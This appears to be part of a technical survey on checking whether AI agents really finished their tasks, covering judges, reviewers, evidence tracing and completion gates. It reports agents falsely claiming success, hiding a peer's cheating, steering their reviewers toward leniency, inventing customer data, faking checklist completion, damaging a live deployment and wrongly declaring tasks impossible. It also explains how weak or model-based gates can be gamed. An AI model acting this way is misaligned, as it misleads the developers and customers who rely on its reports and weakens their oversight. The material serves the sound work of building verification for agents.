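A judge that reads only text has no access to workspace files, database records or the state of an application, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out. The most direct remedy is to inspect these with a program. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared such programs with a judge that read screenshots, using 120 computer tasks. The programs agreed with human reviewers on 113 tasks, while the judge agreed with them on 95. Screenshots showed only part of a terminal window, for example, so the judge had to guess the rest. However, someone has to write a program for each task in advance.

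A judge with tools is more flexible. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' actions to recreate the final state of files, databases and office documents, and let judges explore it. In other tasks, judges had to check agents' research on the web. With tools, judges averaged 0.72 on F1, a score that combines how many cases a checker finds with how often it is right. This was 0.13 higher than without tools, but the judges still gave many wrong verdicts.

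Checking a completion claim is difficult partly because the checker must know what to look at. If the task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation, a single slide without notes proves that the agent failed. In an example from *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 asked for a comparison of every slide instead of looking for one without notes, and the search ended without a verdict.

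Wang and colleagues divided the work between a judge, which decides what to check and when to stop, and a separate model that operates the screen. Without training, judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 agreed with the benchmarks' own evaluators 68% to 70% of the time. They then trained the small model with a reward for correct verdicts, which was larger when it reached them without checking.

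| Judge | Desktop tasks | Phone tasks | Web tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 68.7% |
| Small model, untrained | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| Small model, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

The trained model improved most on desktop tasks, the only kind it had practised on. On web tasks it improved by about one percentage point and was still wrong more than a third of the time. A judge of this size is therefore far from reliable, even with access to the screen. Probing can also change the state being checked, so a careless check could damage the work.

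### Reviewers persuaded by what they read

Better evidence doesn't help if the reviewer gives more weight to someone else's account of it. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes using separate instances of Claude to review other instances' work. A reviewer told to be critical and to ignore existing descriptions gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple cases, but in harder ones the agent's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the agent had achieved something it hadn't.

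Reviewers did better when Greenblatt told them what kind of cheating to look for, although some missed it even then. In one project, several agents worked in parallel to raise a score, and he asked another agent to merge their approaches and describe the differences. The merging agent didn't point out that one approach was blatantly cheating, and Greenblatt wasted time building on the result. When he asked about cheating, the agent immediately confirmed it.

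This suggests asking specific questions, such as "Did the agent run the full test suite after its last edit?", instead of asking for a general opinion. The developer or the harness should probably supply the reviewer's instructions. Greenblatt found that when worker agents started their own reviewers, the workers sometimes gave them instructions that led to much more lenient reviews.

He also found that reviewers' ratings could be poor guides to real progress, because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. A system that keeps whichever attempt the reviewer rates highest could therefore select for misleading reports. He gives no measured rates for these or his other observations.

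Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code and query databases. They first recorded each judge's verdict, then repeated the test with an added sentence claiming, without evidence, that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion. The judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had originally got right, depending on the judge and the type of task.

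In one case, the agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but failed the run because the supposed expert had failed it. Brown and colleagues attribute 67% and 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges to this pattern, in which the judge reaches the right conclusion and then defers.

False notes that the agent had failed usually misled the judges more than false notes that it had succeeded, except on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding issues, where the reverse was true. A note in the middle of the trajectory had about half the effect of one in the judge's instructions. An agent's own report would normally appear in the trajectory and carry less authority than an expert's, so a write-up alone would probably mislead these judges less than 40% of the time.

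### Tracing "all tests pass" back to the evidence

Another approach is to help a person check the claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that links an agent's conclusions to the recorded actions behind them. If the date-parser agent ended with "all tests pass", LEDGER would handle the claim as follows.

1. While the agent works, LEDGER copies the session's transcript and turns each message, tool call and result into a separate record. Ordinary code does this, without a model's interpretation.
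2. It joins the test command and its output into one unit of evidence, using an identifier that they share.
3. A language model called the tracer reads the records and groups them into phases. It might label the test run "validate" and the closing message "claim".
4. The tracer adds labelled links. The agent's edit *produces* the new parser file, the file is *checked_by* the test run, and the test run *supports* the claim.
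5. The developer selects the claim, follows the *supports* link back to the test run, and opens the recorded output.

The developer might find that the command ran only the parser's own tests, or that the agent edited the file again afterwards. If the claim isn't linked to a test run, either the agent never ran the tests or the tracer missed the connection, and the developer can check the original records to find out which.

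Kim and colleagues tried the system on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The first tests passed. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran a second set of tests. In its final report, the agent mentioned only one passing run, but the trace showed which tests covered the original function and which covered the safeguard.

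These two sessions show how the system works, but they don't establish that it helps people find more false claims or find them faster. Kim and colleagues report no accuracy figures, and the tracer can create a wrong link or miss one. A convincing but wrong *supports* link could make a false claim look better founded, so they keep the original records visible and treat the graph as an aid.

Results on a related task suggest how often such links might be wrong. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026), an agent judged whether supplied evidence supported, contradicted or failed to settle each of 2,335 written claims. It chose the right relation 67.6% of the time. It sent 1,270 of the 1,435 problematic claims (89%) back for review, along with 295 of the 900 supported ones (33%). These were factual claims on subjects such as climate and science.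 A claim about a test run should be easier to check because the log records the command and its output.

### Runs that end correctly but break the rules

Checking the final state would settle most completion claims, but an agent can leave the right records and still mishandle the job. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such cases in runs that tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, had scored as successes.

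GPT-5 acted as the judge, with the company's policy, the expected solution and the full conversation. It gave each run a 1 or a 0 on six questions:

- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy accurately?
- Did its claims about its own actions match its tool calls?
- Did it report data accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

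The stricter score multiplies the original result by all six answers, so a single 0 turns a success into a failure.

| Agent and domain | Original success rate | Success rate with all six checks | Share of successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
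| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral did better than Kimi on the original score but worse on the stricter one. Mistral often left the database in the right state but invented prices, confirmation numbers or flight details, which would have misled a customer who relied on them.

Few of these violations were false completion claims. Claims about actions that didn't match the tool calls made up 19% of GPT-5's violations in the airline runs, 15% of Mistral's and 2% of Kimi's. Misstated or broken policies were more common. Some runs also appeared to succeed only because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out.

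Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had rejected and confirmed about 94% of the rejections. Advani's judges did much worse, perhaps because their questions were broader. A judge can spot an invented price by comparing two passages of text, without working out what the whole database should contain. But the review covered only rejected runs, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations alongside its competitors' and came out best, so its judgments may have favored its own.

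## Stopping an agent from finishing too soon

A judge that reads a finished run can warn the user about a false completion claim, but the work is still unfinished. A harness can instead use a completion gate, which checks the work when the agent tries to stop and keeps the run open until the check passes.

### The parts of a completion gate

A completion gate has four parts. For the date parser, they might look like this:

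| Part | In the date-parser project |
|---|---|
| A finish condition, written before work starts | `03/04/2026` gives 3 April, the documentation states the day-first rule, and the full test suite passes |
| A check that the agent can't edit | A script outside the agent's workspace that runs the developer's own copy of the tests |
| A rule for failure | The harness gives the agent the failed items and their output, and the agent continues |
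| A limit on retries | After three attempts, the run ends as "not accepted" |

The harness then runs a short loop:

```
store the finish condition and the check where the agent can't write
repeat up to max_attempts times:
    let the agent work until it stops or reports a blocker
    result = run the check on the delivered work
    if result passes: return "accepted"
    if the agent reported a blocker: return "not accepted" and a report
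    send the failed items back to the agent
return "not accepted" and a report
```

The completion condition has to be written before the work starts, because an agent that writes it afterwards will probably describe whatever it has built. The agent that read the date with the month first, for example, would put 4 March into the condition. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the check command in the task definition, before the agent has met a failure it might try to avoid.

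In this loop, the agent's claim doesn't affect the verdict. *Bounded Loops* (2026) formally requires harnesses to exclude the agent's own claim from any condition that decides whether the work is done. In an experiment by Park and Choi, described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. A gate that relied on the agent's verdict accepted every round, and the project ended 19% below its best earlier state. On a task where the artifact itself showed whether the agent had succeeded, the agent's verdicts matched the results.

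### What a gate accepts and sends back

Suppose agents claim completion on 100 jobs, and 60 of the claims are true. The gate passes 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. It accepts 54 finished jobs and 12 unfinished ones, so 82% of the accepted jobs are finished, up from 60% without the gate. It sends back 28 unfinished jobs and 6 finished ones.

In general, if a share `p` of claims is true and the gate passes a share `a` of true claims and `b` of false ones, the share of accepted claims that are true is

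`p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)`

The benefit depends heavily on how reliable the agent already is. On tau2-bench, where about 93% of completion claims were true, the same gate would send back about 9 finished jobs and 5 unfinished ones out of every 100, so most of the extra work would go into jobs that were already done.

Retries can also undermine a gate if it is a language model whose mistakes are random, because an agent could resubmit the same work until it passes. After three unchanged submissions of each job, the gate would have accepted nearly all of the 60 finished jobs but also about 26 of the 40 unfinished ones, so only 70% of the accepted jobs would be finished. A fixed script avoids this problem because it always gives the same work the same verdict. But if the script rejects a finished job, the agent can pass only by changing correct work.

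### Asking the agent to keep going

In the simplest variant, the "Ralph Wiggum" method, a script or hook restarts the agent each time it stops, without any check. Fu reports that a crude forced loop can reduce early stopping a lot, but gives no figures.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, measured the effect of forced continuation. They tested 17 ways of getting work checked, using seven coding models that each made three attempts at about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In the designs they call completion gates, the agent still did the checking. When it tried to finish, the harness asked it to inspect its changes, told it to run checks, or rejected the completion and told it to continue.

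The table shows the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, and the cost relative to the same agents without the added step.

| What the harness did | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Relative cost (Terminal-Bench; SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a checking instruction to the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 | 1.08; 0.94 |
| Reminded the agent to check during the work (3 designs) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12; 0.85–0.89 |
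| Asked for a recheck early enough to allow repairs | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13; 1.20 |
| Rejected the completion (3 designs) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76; 1.48–1.56 |
| Had a separate critic review the work (4 designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25; 1.00–1.04 |

Rejecting the completion helped on average, but it raised costs by about half or more. Asking the agent to inspect its changes had almost no effect (+0.7 and +0.5 points). The effect of rejection varied widely between models. The best rejection design raised DeepSeek V4-Pro's score on Terminal-Bench by 17.9 points but left GLM-5.2's unchanged. With only about 90 attempts per model in each condition, differences of several points could be due to chance.

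In one successful case, MiniMax-M2.5 had written a search pattern for log files. After the harness rejected its completion, the agent found that the pattern missed dates that came before the IP address, and fixed it. In another case, the harness asked Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck a website deployment. The agent published test content to the live branches, left it there, and failed the task.

The Kimi case shows how forcing an agent to continue can damage finished work. After a rejection written as a user message, agents changed files in 86% to 96% of runs, depending on the model. Without intervention, agents solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. If about the same share of rejected runs were already correct, agents must have changed files in most of those too. Many of the changes may have been harmless, such as extra tests, and the average score still rose. But a harness that rejects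 every completion will also send agents back to work that was already correct.

Forcing an agent to continue is easier to justify when a strong check can confirm the result, as with the Lean proofs that GPT-6 Astra finished after the harness made it keep working.

### Stop hooks and goal conditions

Coding tools now include ready-made gates. In Claude Code, a Stop hook runs each time the agent finishes a turn and can block it from stopping. The hook can be a script or a prompt for a language model. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a simpler version, in which the developer types `/goal` followed by a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean". After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation and returns one of three verdicts:

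- not yet met, in which case the agent continues and receives the reason as guidance
- met, which clears the goal
- impossible, which also clears the goal and records a failure

The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what has appeared in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises developers to state one measurable end state, how the agent should prove it, and anything that must not change. For the date parser, "the bug is fixed" would be a poor condition because the agent could meet it just by confidently claiming success. A better condition would name the test command, require it to exit without errors, and forbid changes to existing tests. A script that the agent can't edit is safer still because it can run the tests itself.

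A check that stops an agent from finishing can cause an endless loop. To prevent this, a developer can add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to a goal, and Claude Code also stops the loop if the agent goes several turns without using a tool. According to Anthropic's hooks guide, Claude Code overrides a Stop hook after it has blocked the agent eight times in a row without progress, though developers can raise this limit. The turn then ends with a warning, so software that treats the end of the turn as success would accept work that never passed the check.

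Some stop rules rely on a phrase or marker that the agent writes. In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 a checklist to complete before it could exit. A stop hook kept the agent working until it wrote a sentence promising that it had finished the task and gone through the whole list. The agent didn't follow the checklist well without the hook, but even with the hook it sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. It also fixed some of the problems it found and skipped the remaining steps, or documented a problem as "future work" instead of fixing it. Greenblatt had to make it restart the checklist after each repair.

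*The Unreliable Progress Bar* compared a gate that relied on the agent's marker with one that let the harness decide when to stop. The marker gate ended 114 of 336 sessions correctly, and the harness-controlled gate ended 164. The marker gate shut down 62 sessions because the agent replied without a marker, while only 8 ended because the agent declared completion too early. Letting the harness decide therefore helped mainly by preventing accidental shutdowns, though more than half of the sessions under that gate still didn't end correctly.

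### Lists with a pass mark for each requirement

An agent can easily overlook things when it has only a single condition to meet, such as "the application works." *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes Anthropic's harness for long projects, in which the first agent turns the request into a file of requirements, often more than 200. Every entry starts as `passes: false` and includes the steps for testing it. One entry covers whether a "new chat" button creates a fresh conversation. Later agents work through the list and update the `passes` values.

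For the date-parser project, the changelog entry would stay marked as failing until someone wrote it, which makes it harder to forget. The list is weaker as a gate, because the agent that does the work can also change the marks. According to an account from the conference organiser AI Engineer, Anthropic chose JSON because models are less likely to overwrite it, but an agent still can. Agents also often marked features as complete after running narrow tests, without trying them in the interface. A stricter harness would let the agent read the list but let only the check change the marks.

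Greenblatt found that a very thorough checklist made Opus 4.6 worse overall because the model spent too long on unproductive steps. Without the checklist, the model often skipped parts of the task. He settled on a shorter checklist with separate checks outside the agent, which mostly solved the problem but slowed the work and caused bloat. Repeated self-checking also added a large overhead in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

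### A separate agent that tests the work

In an engineering post, Anthropic describes a harness in which one agent plans an application, another builds it, and a third tests it in a browser as a user would. Before the builder writes code for each stage, it and the tester agree on what "done" means. One stage, which covered a level editor for a game maker, had 27 criteria. The tester also scores the work on broader qualities such as functionality and visual design. If any score is below its threshold, the stage fails and the builder gets specific feedback.

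The engineer compared this harness with a single agent on the same one-sentence request for a game maker. The single agent's version looked plausible, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness's version was playable, but it cost more than 20 times as much. The engineer ran each only once, and the harness's planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

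At first, the evaluator identified real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer spent several rounds reading its logs and rewriting its prompt before its judgments seemed reasonable.

Zhang and colleagues' critics are better evidence that a separate evaluator helps. The critic started with a fresh context, could run its own tests in the agent's workspace, and sent its findings back to the agent for repair. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also tested rejection designs, which gave the agent another chance without telling it what was wrong. On Terminal-Bench, the best critic design gained 9.5 points and the best rejection design gained 6.0, and the critic was much cheaper. On SWE-bench Verified, the gains were similar (6.6 and 6.2 points), so the critic's main advantage there was its lower cost.

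In one task, Qwen3.7-Max translated a COBOL program into Python, and its own tests of valid and invalid transactions passed. The critic tried a subtraction that went below zero and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original record format doesn't allow. The agent reproduced the error, repaired it and passed the hidden tests. Park recommended this kind of counterexample but didn't test it.

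More reviews helped a little. One round with one critic gave 62.7% accuracy on Terminal-Bench, two rounds gave 65.6%, and four gave 66.1%. Since the last two rounds added only half a point, a limit of two or three attempts seems sensible for tasks like these. A critic can also find a fault too late. In one run, the critic correctly reported that a program didn't clean up after a cancelled job, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair.

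Whether an evaluator is worth using also depends on the model. Anthropic found that with Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks the agent could already do reliably, but still useful for harder ones, such as building a music-production program. This is as expected, since an evaluator has fewer false claims to catch when the agent is usually right.

### Reading the result back

A harness can also have the agent check each change soon after making it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents followed only 6% to 14% of their edits with a recognised check before editing again or finishing. Reminding them to check raised average scores on Terminal-Bench by 3.5 to 5.4 points and reduced the amount of text they generated, so reminders are a sensible first step. But an agent may check the wrong thing. For example, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that its faster database query returned the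 same output but never checked whether it met the required speed. In *RUIBench*, automatic checks on a robot's grasps and placements didn't reduce the number of false claims.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that operates desktop applications mostly through code. When the main agent tries to finish, a separate model checks the work. This model receives only the user's request and read access to the computer, not the agent's account of what it did. It has to find the saved result itself and can't rely on evidence from a side file that the agent created. If it rejects the work, the agent gets up to three rounds to fix it.

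In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the gate found only 8 in the calendar's own storage. This kind of check would also catch the missing PDF in the Word example.

With the gate, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 26.9% of 108 tasks, compared with 23.1% without it. The difference is four tasks, which could be due to chance. The gate sent back 28 tasks, and the model went on to fully complete 6 of them.

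The gate's final approval was almost no evidence that a task was complete. It approved 28 of the 29 fully successful results, but also 68 of the 76 imperfect ones that reached it. Only 29% of approved results were fully correct, compared with 28% of all the results it checked. These verdicts came after any repairs, so they exclude faults the agent had already fixed. Yang and colleagues explain that the gate could detect a missing or misplaced file but usually couldn't detect a wrong value. When it interpreted the same source in the same way as the agent, it reached the same wrong answer.

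### Weak gates and tasks without a clear finish

An agent can treat passing a gate as finishing the task, as Fu's agents did with the shallow checks they expected. If the date-parser gate tests only `03/04/2026`, the stub that always returns 3 April will pass. Hiding some tests helps, but each failure message reveals part of the hidden tests, which is another reason to limit retries.

A good gate can also weaken as the project changes. *Bounded Loops* distinguishes stale gates from hollow ones. A stale gate rejects legitimate work because its reference data is out of date, and somebody usually complains. A hollow gate still runs but no longer constrains anything, for example because developers have moved the date parser to a new file and the gate still tests the old one. Nobody complains about a hollow gate because it always passes. The paper proposes regularly rerunning the gate on a fixed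 set of examples to check that it still rejects the bad ones.

Some tasks have no finish condition that a program can check. For web design, Anthropic replaced the question "Is this design beautiful?" with four criteria, including originality and technical craft. This made grading more consistent, but telling the agents that the best designs were "museum quality" made the designs look more alike.

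Zhang and colleagues found that review can still help with such work. They had people compare games, 3D tools and other visual artifacts without knowing how the agents had made them. With the four critic designs, the reviewed version was preferred more often than the original, by 13 to 24 percentage points. Asking the agent to recheck its own work gave an advantage of only about 3 points. For an essay or a research plan, a gate can check that every requested part exists, but a person will probably have to judge the quality.

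### What to report when the gate cannot be passed

Sometimes the task is impossible, and continuing only wastes the budget. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that needed outside help to continue. Evidence that the agents were stuck usually appeared within a few steps, but they often kept trying, used unwanted workarounds, or claimed success. Giving them a tool to ask for help reduced the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%.

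An agent can also misuse the option to report that it is blocked. Greenblatt found that agents often declared a difficult result impossible when it probably wasn't. The harness should therefore ask for evidence of the blocker, such as the command that failed and its output.

Chen and colleagues found that agents' requests for help reliably named the blocker but often left out how much work they had done and what they had verified. The person taking over needs both. For the date parser, a useful report might be:

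```
Status:          NOT ACCEPTED, stopped after 3 of 3 attempts
Verified:        03/04/2026 gives 3 April; 212 of 214 tests pass
Failing:         2 tests for the older date format (output attached)
Unverified:      documentation rewritten, examples not run
Not started:     changelog entry
Tried:           two fixes for the older format; each broke other tests
Blocker:         the specification gives two rules for that format
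Needed from you: which rule to follow
Left behind:     edits on branch date-fix; nothing deployed
```

The harness should fill in the status, test results and number of attempts because it has direct access to them. The agent has to supply the rest, so the developer should treat those lines as unverified claims. The status should go at the top so that someone who reads only the first line will see that the work isn't done.
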